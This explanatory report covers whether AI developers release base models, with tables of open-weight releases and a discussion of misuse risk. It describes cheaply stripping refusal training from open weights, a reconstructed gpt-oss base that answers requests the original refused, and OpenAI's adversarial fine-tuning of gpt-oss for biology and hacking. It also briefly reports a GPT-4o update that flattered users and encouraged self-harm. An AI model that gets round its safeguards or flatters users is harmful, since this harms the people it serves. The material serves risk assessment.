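OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found little overall difference between the base and tuned models, which averaged 73.7% and 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of a wide set of exams. On some individual exams the differences were large. The base model did better on SAT mathematics (91.4% against 86.2%) and SAT writing (90.9% against 84.1%), but worse on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools (57.5% against 67.5%), and on a chemistry olympiad paper (51.7% against 63.3%).

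These exams show that GPT-4 already had the knowledge after pretraining. How GPT-4-base compares with its tuned counterpart depends heavily on the task. It looked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but much worse when it had to run a country in a two-week simulation.

### What OpenAI offers researchers now

The Researcher Access Program still exists, but its current terms don't appear to cover GPT-4-base. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants get up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work on "any of our publicly available models". GPT-4-base was never publicly available. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation, or a nonprofit that does research, so researchers with no institution wouldn't qualify. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine, and reviews applications every three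 months.

The option that the forum user saw may have disappeared in February 2025, when OpenAI announced on its grants site that applications were open again "after making updates". OpenAI didn't list the updates.

Some of the research that OpenAI says it wants to support would benefit from access to a base model. In August 2026 the grants site still invited work on what objective, if any, a model is pursuing, and on how to extract knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, which also describes the programme, included research questions in June 2026 about how models generalise to new tasks. Researchers whose credits cover only tuned models can study how those models behave, but can't compare them with the base models OpenAI started from.

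OpenAI doesn't mention GPT-4-base in its current descriptions of the programme, even to announce its withdrawal. New applicants evidently can't get the model with the standard credits. It is unknown whether OpenAI let earlier users keep their access or would agree to a private arrangement.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger programme for academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that each participant will get a year of access roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, and may invite four collaborators. The accounts include GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time. The first 10,000 researchers were to start that summer, at institutions such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, and the rest by the end of 2027.

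The programme helps mathematicians and biologists who want a capable assistant much more than it helps people who study AI itself. Axios points out that model weights and training data are a central request from AI researchers, and the programme provides neither. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that restricting access to weights helps to prevent misuse. Researchers reply that limited access hinders independent evaluation, reproducibility and safety work.

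In 2023, OpenAI let researchers query GPT-4-base without giving them the weights. The argument about weights doesn't address this kind of access. A developer would need another reason not to host a base model for approved academics, such as what they might get it to write or the cost of running it for so few people.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

The two game studies offer limited evidence of Anthropic's practice in 2023. Both teams thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for researcher access, but the Anthropic models they tested, Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, were tuned models. GPT-4-base was the only base model in either study. Anthropic was evidently willing to help outside researchers, but nothing in these papers indicates that it gave them access to a base model.

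Google was more restrictive in at least one case. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Flan-PaLM 540B and Med-PaLM, two tuned models that Google's researchers had tested on medical questions. Google hadn't made either model public, so they had to take the scores from Google's paper. Researchers who couldn't query even the tuned models could hardly expect access to the base model. This was in early 2023, before Google had released any Gemini model, so it's weak evidence about what Google does now.

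Google, xAI and Meta have all published base weights for some of their models, including Gemma, Grok-1 and Llama, so they can't be opposed to releasing base models in principle. But those releases don't include the base versions of Gemini, xAI's later closed models or Meta's closed Muse models.

It is unclear whether any of these four companies gives approved researchers or outside evaluators access to the base version of a closed model. A company with no public programme could still do so in secret. One outside tester has written that OpenAI gave a handful of researchers access to GPT-4 before its release, under an agreement that forbade them to mention that the programme existed. Outsiders know about the use of GPT-4-base mainly because Altman announced it and a few users published their work. If another developer had given a team access to a base model under a similar agreement, there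 might be no public record of it.

A policy of preserving retired models wouldn't give outsiders access to base models either. A company can store a model's weights for decades without letting anyone outside query them. It could also keep the tuned version that customers used and discard the base model.

### Why evaluators may not need a base model

Developers who want to give outsiders a model that doesn't refuse requests usually offer a "helpful-only" model instead of a base model. This is a tuned model trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones. It is useful to an evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because it will try to answer, while the ordinary tuned model may refuse. A base model has no trained refusals, but it may respond to a question about chemistry with ten more questions about chemistry, and the evaluator then can't tell whether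 it lacks the knowledge or the prompt was poor.

Developers often describe outside testing in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks published with the model. If a system card reports tests "without safeguards", the testers may have used a helpful-only model. They may also have used the ordinary tuned model with its external filters switched off, which would not remove the refusals it learned in post-training. Neither kind of test is evidence that an outsider had access to the base model.

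The difference also weakens one argument in the war-game study. Rivera and colleagues thought their GPT-4-base results were relevant to deployed models because it seems easy to return a tuned model to its "base state" by further training, and because users can get around refusals with carefully written prompts. But a model stripped of its refusals can still follow instructions, which makes it closer to a helpful-only model than to a base model. None of the five models they tested was helpful-only.

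A helpful-only GPT-4 would have been a valuable sixth player. If it had launched as many nuclear attacks as GPT-4-base, refusal training would be the likely reason that the released GPT-4 launched none. If it had launched none, the reason would be the training that taught GPT-4 to follow instructions and play a consistent role. Researchers need all three versions of the same model to separate these explanations, but in 2023 OpenAI offered only the base and released versions.

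## Which open-weight developers publish base models, and which publish only tuned ones?

OpenAI could choose who used GPT-4-base because it kept the weights on its own servers. Meta tried to be nearly as selective about who used some of its base models, but it distributed the weights and lost control of them in about a week.

### Llama and the 2023 leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a set of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and published no tuned version. Researchers had to apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but it could no longer get the model back.

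Ten days after LLaMA's weights leaked, researchers at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. They fine-tuned it on 52,000 instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Anyone with the leaked weights could do much the same.

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped selecting among applicants. It published base and chat versions together and allowed commercial use by all but the very largest technology companies. It withheld one size, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour. Meta withheld both the base and chat versions of that size, so its concern was evidently not specific to base models.

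Meta also released Llama 3.1 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) in both base and tuned versions. It released Llama 3.3 only as a tuned model, but that model was an update to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose base was already public.

### The record, model by model

The table gives total parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

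| Developer and model | Release | Size | Base weights published? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta LLaMA | Feb 2023 | 7B–65B | Yes, and no tuned model | Non-commercial research |
| Meta Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 7B–70B | Yes | Llama 2 licence |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 8B–405B | Yes | Llama 3.1 licence |
| Meta Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | 109B, 400B | Yes | Llama 4 licence |
| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | 7B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
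| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | Apr 2024 | 141B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 123B | No | Mistral research licence |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | 675B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| xAI Grok-1 | Mar 2024 | 314B | Yes, and no tuned model | Apache 2.0 |
| xAI Grok 2 | Aug 2025 | About 270B | No | Grok 2 licence |
| Google Gemma 3 | Mar 2025 | 1B–27B | Yes | Gemma terms |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 | Sep 2024 | 0.5B–72B | Yes | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
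| Alibaba Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | 0.6B–235B | Yes, except 32B and 235B | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Next | Sep 2025 | 80B | No | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B | Yes | DeepSeek licence |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 671B | Yes | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | 284B, 1.6T | Yes | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Aug 2026 | 1.7T | No new base | MIT |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | 21B, 117B | No | Apache 2.0 |
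| Moonshot Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T | Yes | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | 1.1T | No | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T | No | Kimi K3 licence |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355B | Yes | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-5, 5.2 and 5.3 | From Feb 2026 | 744B (GLM-5) | None known | MIT for 5 and 5.2, "other" for 5.3 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash | Dec 2025 | 309B | Yes | MIT |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 1.02T | Yes | MIT |
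| Arcee Trinity Large | Jan 2026 | 400B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Allen Institute Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | 7B, 32B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

A developer can use a permissive licence and still withhold the base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, but published only the tuned models. Meta did publish the LLaMA base models, but under a licence that barred commercial use.

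Model size is a better guide to whether the base is public. Every model in the table with 30 billion parameters or fewer has a public base except gpt-oss-20b. Most of the models without a public base were the largest their developer had openly released at the time.

Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 publish more than a base model. The Allen Institute also releases training data, code and checkpoints from partway through training, so that outsiders can study how the model was developed. That would be much harder without the base model.

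The term "open weights" doesn't make clear which of a model's weights are open, so the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models' openness, records base weights and end-user weights separately. It found both for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. For the next generation, Xiaomi specified that the weights it was opening included the base model.

### DeepSeek publishes both versions

DeepSeek published base weights for V3, V3.1 and V4. V4 comes in two sizes, and its model page offers a base and a tuned version of each under the MIT licence. DeepSeek's launch announcement (2026) promotes only the tuned versions. DeepSeek seems to treat publishing a base model as routine.

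Publishing both versions lets outsiders see what post-training changed. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base scored 55.2, while the tuned V4-Pro scored 45.0 when it answered immediately and 57.9 when it reasoned at length first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the base model scored 73.5, and the tuned model scored 82.9 without lengthy reasoning and 87.5 with it. These results fit GPT-4's exam results, where much of the model's knowledge already came from pretraining. DeepSeek gave the base model 25 worked examples on the first test and five on the second, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but anyone with enough hardware can rerun both models under the same conditions.

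Few people have the hardware to run V4-Pro-Base. It stores most of its 1.6 trillion parameters in eight bits each, so the weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory.

### R1-Zero and what others could repeat

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known experiment on a published base model. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check.

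For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. A program gave each answer a reward rᵢ for being correct, and another for putting the reasoning inside the right markers. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If every answer in a group was right, or every answer was wrong, the model learned nothing from that group, because no answer was better than average. The model was never given worked solutions to imitate. According to DeepSeek's original paper, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

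Repeating this experiment requires a base model. If researchers started from a tuned model that already solved problems step by step, they couldn't tell whether it had learned to do so from reinforcement learning or from the earlier fine-tuning.

Because V3-Base was public, outsiders could also check what the model did before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero, partway through training, stopped and reconsidered its approach. Liu and colleagues looked for such moments in V3-Base and found some. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create this behaviour, though it probably made it more common.

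DeepSeek released both its method and its 671-billion-parameter base model, but most teams could not afford to retrain a model that large, so they tried the method on smaller bases. Alibaba supplied most of these, very often Qwen2.5. DAPO, a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base and reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for its own run on the same base.

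### V4-Pro in August 2026

DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4-Pro in August. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, Willison (2026) wrote that the replacement had 1.7 trillion parameters and was at first available only through hosted access. He then added that its weights had appeared on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their models.

The August version has no published base of its own. DeepSeek describes it as built on the preview's "model structure", with an added module that speeds up text generation. The module may account for the extra parameters. The August version probably came from the base DeepSeek published in April, but "structure" could mean only the network's design.

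DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, in April and 62.7 in August. If both versions used the same base model, the improvement came from post-training. Anyone starting from V4-Pro-Base would then need a post-training recipe as good as DeepSeek's newest one to match its product, and publishing the base doesn't reveal that recipe.

### Qwen3's two missing bases

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in eight sizes on 29 April 2025 but published base models for only six. It published none for the 32B model or for the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. The team's announcement nonetheless said that the tuned models "along with their pre-trained counterparts" were now available.

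Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, praised the Qwen3 release in his newsletter, Interconnects, for including base models. Five days later he corrected the post (*Qwen 3*, 2025) to say that two were missing, which he called "surprising". This was a change from Qwen2.5, which had come with a base model at every size, including the 32B one that the DAPO team used.

Qwen nevertheless reported results for both base models it did not release. Its announcement rates Qwen3-32B-Base as equal to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base, and it used the base of its largest model, Qwen3-235B, in benchmark comparisons. Outsiders can't check either result. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, compared its own Kimi K2 base with others, it used the older Qwen2.5-72B because the Qwen3-235B base was not open, as the company explains in *Kimi K2 Base*.

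Qwen also did not publish the base model for Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from September 2025. In *No base model*, a Hugging Face discussion started by ricardo-rei, a user complained of having read that the Qwen3-Next base outperformed Qwen3-32B-Base at a tenth of the training cost, but being unable to find the Qwen3-Next base. Qwen had published neither of the two base models it compared.

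Users repeatedly asked for the missing base models. One, writing on the Qwen page for the 235B model, wanted to reproduce the benchmark results, test how performance changes with size, and fine-tune a model for fields such as novels instead of mathematics and code. Someone replied "Patience, young Padawan", but it is unclear whether that person worked for Qwen, so the reply can't be taken as a promise.

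The Hugging Face page for Qwen's 32B model has six threads asking for the base model, the first posted around the time of release and the last about six months later. The Qwen team does not appear to have publicly explained why it hasn't released the base model.

Any explanation for why Qwen withheld the base of its 32B model is a guess. It could have begun as an oversight, but that wouldn't explain why the base stayed unpublished after months of requests. Size doesn't explain it well either, because Qwen published the base of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has almost as many parameters, though it uses only 3 billion per token.

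The best clue to why Qwen withheld two of the base models is how it trained the tuned ones. According to Interconnects, only the 235B and 32B models went through the full post-training process. Qwen made the smaller tuned models mainly by distillation, training them on the outputs of larger ones. The two missing bases are therefore those of the models that received the most post-training effort. Qwen may not have wanted to give competitors the starting points of its best models, but the facts also fit a plan to keep those bases for later products.

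Qwen's July 2025 updates to the 235B model were also tuned models. Qwen's release log lists one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, so neither supplied the missing base model. Alibaba continued to release open models in 2026, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B, which Product Hunt's *Qwen3* dates to April. Whether these two came with base models is unconfirmed, so they are not in the table.

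### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published two tuned models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which was a base model. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI trained the new models with supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, much as it did o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models.

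In its announcement, OpenAI calls the models "entirely customizable" and encourages developers to fine-tune them, but it doesn't mention a base version or give a reason for leaving one out. OpenAI did describe how it tested what an attacker could do with the tuned weights. Those tests alone can't explain why it released no base model, since OpenAI concluded from them that the release was safe enough.

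OpenAI withheld the base models for gpt-oss, which Interconnects' *gpt-oss* says anyone following the field would have expected. Lambert still thought the decision mattered "substantially for researchers" and suggested that OpenAI could earn goodwill by releasing them. He added that these base models would have been awkward to work with, because researchers prefer small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that use all of their parameters for every token, and neither gpt-oss model is like that. OpenAI also released the weights in a compressed four-bit format. Lambert expected researchers to keep using Qwen.

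### An attempt to get the base back

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who was also working at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base within two weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-20b. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Morris wanted to undo OpenAI's post-training. He guessed that the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining, so a small change might make it behave like a base model again. He trained new parameters, equal to about 0.3% of the model's total, on ordinary web text and merged them into the model.

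The modified model continued text instead of reasoning step by step, and it answered some requests that OpenAI's version would refuse. Morris also tested it with excerpts from six books, and it reproduced passages from three of them word for word. A small amount of training on web pages is unlikely to have taught it whole passages from books, so it had probably memorised them in pretraining, and OpenAI's post-training had made them harder to extract without erasing them. But six excerpts are a very small sample, and well-known passages appear widely on the web.

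OpenAI published only W + Δ, where W is the original base weights and Δ is the total change OpenAI made in post-training. Morris found a further change, D, that made W + Δ + D good at predicting web text. D did not have to be the reverse of Δ, because very different weights can produce similar text. Morris did not recover W, and he did not claim to. Recovering it would require subtracting Δ, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

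For this reason, Morris described the result as having recovered, with some error, the base model's "distribution", meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Even this more modest claim is hard to test, because measuring the error would require the original base model for comparison. Morris also trained on a public collection of web pages rather than OpenAI's own data, so if the model now writes like the web, that could come from his training or from the original base model.

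Some of the model's assistant behavior also remained. When Morris wrote a prompt as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes responded like a polite chatbot again. In OpenAI's original chat format, it could still solve reasoning problems, though less well than before. A true base model might also respond as an assistant if the prompt looked like a chat transcript, but it would not have had OpenAI's reasoning training.

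Morris planned to try the method on other tuned models, such as Qwen's. Sizes whose base is public would provide a much better test, since he could compare the reconstruction with the actual base model. His gpt-oss reconstruction is a useful substitute for the base model for some purposes, such as looking for memorised text, but a poor one for studying what OpenAI's post-training did, because any difference between the reconstruction and the released model could come from Morris's training or from OpenAI's.

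### Moonshot and Z.ai stop publishing bases

Moonshot AI published Kimi K2's base model alongside the tuned one in July 2025. In May 2026 the company still listed K2-Base on Hugging Face, but it listed no base for the two models that followed, K2.5 and K2.6. To make K2.5, Moonshot trained K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images before post-training, so K2-Base is an earlier stage of the same line rather than the exact base of K2.5.

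Kimi K3 is the largest open-weight model in the table, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* offers "the full Kimi K3 model weights", but these are for a single tuned model that always reasons before it answers. Moonshot was open about other parts of its work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it also published a technical report, fast low-level code for running the model, and tools for operating AI agents on a large scale.

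Moonshot's licence became stricter at the same time. Under the terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Large consumer products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence lets users fine-tune the model freely, but they have to start from the tuned version.

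LLMBase's *Kimi AI Models* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained successor to K3. By November 2026, NVIDIA was listing K3.1 Pro as a downloadable model.

Z.ai published a base model with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, but apparently not with any of the GLM-5 models. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice GLM-4.5's 355 billion, according to its model card, *GLM-5*. Interfaze's *GLM 5.3* reproduces a statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai has made at least two products from a base that the public can't download. Z.ai's licence terms may have changed too. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes Z.ai advertising that model's MIT licence as having "no regional limits", whereas the Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* lists the licence only as "other".

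Competitors have had to work around gaps in which base models are published. Xiaomi could compare the base of MiMo-V2.5-Pro with DeepSeek's newest bases, from April 2026, but its comparison with Moonshot used the Kimi K2 base from July 2025.

Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai seems to have explained the change. Low demand for base models is one possible reason. In the spring of 2026, Hugging Face showed about 9,900 recent downloads for K2-Base and 823,000 for the main tuned version of K2. The difference was even greater for DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro-Base had 11,400 downloads while the tuned V4-Pro had nearly 3 million.

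These download figures exaggerate how much more useful tuned models are than base models. Companies that run a tuned model on many machines may download it repeatedly, while one download of a base model can lead to a new model that thousands of people use. DeepSeek published its V4 bases even though Moonshot's experience suggested that few people would download them. A developer that has finished a tuned model already has the base, so low demand gives it little reason either to publish the base or to withhold it.

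### Is tuned-only release becoming more common?

The fairest way to count release decisions among the largest open models is to take those with more than 100 billion parameters and count each new base model once. Otherwise every tuned update, such as DeepSeek's in August 2026, would look like another decision to withhold a base. K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each count as new because their developers continued pretraining before post-training them. The GLM-5 models together count once, as do the two sizes of Llama 4 and the two sizes of DeepSeek-V4.

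| Year | New models above 100B in the release table | Released without a base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 1 (Mistral Large 2) | 20% |
| 2025 | 9 | 3 (Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 2) | 33% |
| 2026 | 6 | 3 (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K3) | 50% |

The share rises each year, but a single model can change it a lot, and two companies account for all three cases in 2026. The release table leaves out MiMo-V2.6, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Glimmer because it is unconfirmed whether their developers published base models. If these three models were all large enough to count and came with a base, the share for 2026 would fall to a third, the same as in 2025.

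Following each developer over time gives somewhat stronger evidence. Moonshot, Z.ai, xAI and Alibaba all published the base of an earlier flagship and then withheld the base of a later, larger or more advanced one. OpenAI did the same if GPT-2 counts as the earlier model. Only Mistral did the reverse, withholding the base of Large 2 and then publishing that of Large 3. DeepSeek and Xiaomi kept publishing base models even after their models passed a trillion parameters, so size alone doesn't force a developer to stop.

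## Does withholding a base model reduce misuse?

Preventing misuse is an obvious reason to keep a base model private. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Users can also steer it into any voice or role, so someone running an influence campaign could have it write as a hundred different people, without the uniform politeness that makes chatbot text recognizable. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further for a harmful purpose without first undoing the developer's post-training.

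A supporter of withholding can argue that even rare misuse justifies it, because few people want a base model, the worst outcomes are very bad, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last point. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

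How well the argument holds up depends on whether the developer would otherwise host the base model or publish its weights.

### Hosting a base model gives up one protection

The table compares the protections a developer would have if it served the base model from the same computers it already uses to serve a tuned model to customers.

| Protection | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | No |
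| Identity checks on customers | Yes | Yes |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Yes | Yes, though they may need adapting |
| Monitoring for patterns of misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Usage limits | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawal of one account or the whole model | Yes | Yes |

Refusals are the only one of these controls built into the model. The developer runs the others outside it, and can do so whether or not the model has been post-trained. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues listed several of these external controls as advantages of hosting a model.

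Filters are the least certain entry in the table. Developers presumably build them mainly for conversations, where users ask for harmful content explicitly. A base model's user might instead supply the first half of a document that contains no request. A developer could retrain its filters on such documents, but this would take work, and the filters might be less accurate at first.

Refusals are also less reliable than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues note that prompts can get around the safety training of hosted models as well as downloadable ones. Customers can also override a closed model's safety training if the developer lets them fine-tune it through an API, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. A company that sells hosted fine-tuning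 therefore already relies heavily on its other protections.

The loss of refusals matters most when a model is capable enough to help with something like a biological weapon and anyone with a credit card can use it. Filters would then have to catch nearly every dangerous exchange, since the model wouldn't reliably refuse. This is the strongest argument for withholding a base model from the public, but it's a much weaker argument for withholding it from everyone. A developer can limit access to a few dozen researchers whose identities it has checked and read their queries if something looks wrong. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-4-base.

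### How useful is a base model to someone who wants to do harm?

A base model is often less helpful to a misuser than a tuned model without its refusals. OpenAI warned that following instructions made InstructGPT easier to misuse, which implies that a base model should be harder to misuse. Someone with little expertise who wants help with a long technical task needs a model that sticks to the question, corrects misunderstandings and keeps track of earlier steps. Someone who wants to automate a cyberattack needs a model that can operate software tools. Developers teach most of these skills in post-training.

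Writing in bulk is probably an exception. Fake reviews, spam and political comments don't require a model to follow complicated instructions, and a base model's varied output would be an advantage.

Few studies directly compare how useful base and tuned models are for causing harm. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that poor instruction-following makes base models safe, and report that base models' outputs can be as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. This is good evidence against relying on poor instruction-following as a safeguard, but weaker evidence that base models are as useful to a misuser as tuned ones, because a text can be harmful without being accurate enough to help anyone carry out an attack. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

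OpenAI's researchers used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed reasoning model, to get an upper estimate of what an attacker could do with it. They evidently considered this version a better stand-in for the worst case than a base model, which suggests that withholding the base model may do little to reduce misuse. GPT-4-base's nuclear attacks in the war game don't settle the question either, since they were moves in a fictional conflict and helped no real attacker.

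A better test would compare a base model, the tuned model made from it, and a helpful-only version on the same harmful-use tasks, and check whether their answers were correct. Until someone publishes such a test for a recent model, the most reasonable view is that a base model is more useful for misuse than its awkwardness suggests, but usually less useful than a helpful-only model.

### Open weights: the tuned model is already enough

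Refusal training provides much less protection when a model's weights are public, so withholding a base model that lacks this training also provides much less. Research reviewed by Casper and colleagues shows that people can remove refusal training from downloadable models at low cost, and thousands of these altered models are already public.

Publishing only the tuned weights doesn't stop people from getting a model that won't refuse, because they can alter the tuned model to remove its refusals. The altered model also has the instruction-following, reasoning and tool use that a base model lacks, so a misuser who can choose between the two will usually prefer it.

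Developers sometimes ship filters alongside open weights, but a user can simply run either version without them.

Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups, which helps to show who might still gain from a base model:

- ordinary users, who run models as they find them
- skilled developers, who can make small modifications on one machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model
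- well-resourced actors, whose expertise and computing power are comparable to the developer's

Ordinary users gain the least, even though refusals would be most likely to stop them. Tse and colleagues point out that these users don't need to modify a model themselves, because someone more skilled can do it once and post the result. Skilled developers gain a little more choice, but the tuned model is a more convenient starting point for most of what they might want to do.

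Professional teams and well-resourced actors have the most use for a base model. They could post-train it from scratch or continue its pretraining on a specialised subject, and the developer's assistant training might interfere with both. These groups also have the most alternatives, including other developers' base models. Withholding one more base model might slow them down or leave them with a somewhat worse model, but probably wouldn't stop them.

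The argument for withholding a base model is much stronger if the developer also withholds the tuned weights. But then it's mostly an argument for keeping the whole model closed, not the base in particular.

### Marginal risk

So far the question has been how much harm a base model adds to what people can already do, which is called its marginal risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, made this idea central to American policy on open models in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It defined marginal risks as those unique to publishing a model's weights, relative to the risks of existing technologies, including closed models.

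The idea can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = H(E + R) − H(E)

H is the expected harm, E is everything already available to a misuser, and R is the new release. Because E changes over time, the same model can have a high marginal risk on one date and almost none on another.

In an invented example, a score from 0 to 100 measures how much a model could help a skilled misuser after any modifications they can make, and harm depends only on the highest score among public models. A developer publishes a base model that scores 60 when the best public model scores 45, which raises the maximum by 15 points. If the developer instead waits a year and two rivals publish models that score 60 in the meantime, releasing the same base model does not raise the maximum.

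Now suppose the developer published its tuned model first, and that model is also worth 60 once someone has removed its refusals. If the base is worth 55 because it follows instructions poorly, publishing it adds nothing. If it's worth 62 to a team that can do its own post-training, publishing it adds two points. Withholding the base can prevent only that two-point increase, not the 15 points that came with the tuned model.

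A new release can add risk without being the most capable model available, for example by being cheaper to run or easier to modify. Two equally capable models may also be good at different things. But these considerations apply to any release, and they seldom give someone a reason to choose a base model for misuse, since it costs as much to run as its tuned counterpart and is harder to use.

Marginal risk has a more serious weakness when developers assess one release at a time. Five releases that each raise the maximum by three points would take it from 45 to 60, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. OpenAI's researchers raise the same concern about their own study of gpt-oss and argue that developers should also consider absolute risk.

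The choice of baseline also matters. NTIA's definition counts closed models among the existing technologies, but an attacker can't use a closed model as freely as a downloaded one. A released model that adds nothing compared with the best closed model may still be the most dangerous model anyone can run without supervision.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most detailed study of this kind alongside gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It assumes a technically skilled attacker who has a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

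OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused harmful requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version could also search the web. OpenAI compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own o3, which it had judged to be below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

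The table shows how the version trained for biology did.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in laboratory procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
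| TroubleshootingBench (diagnosing faults in experiments) | Worse | Better than the models compared |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on average | About the same | Around 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with web search |

The extra training helped less with hacking. No version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that gpt-oss did not refuse these tasks even before the extra training. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

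According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available, without significantly advancing it.

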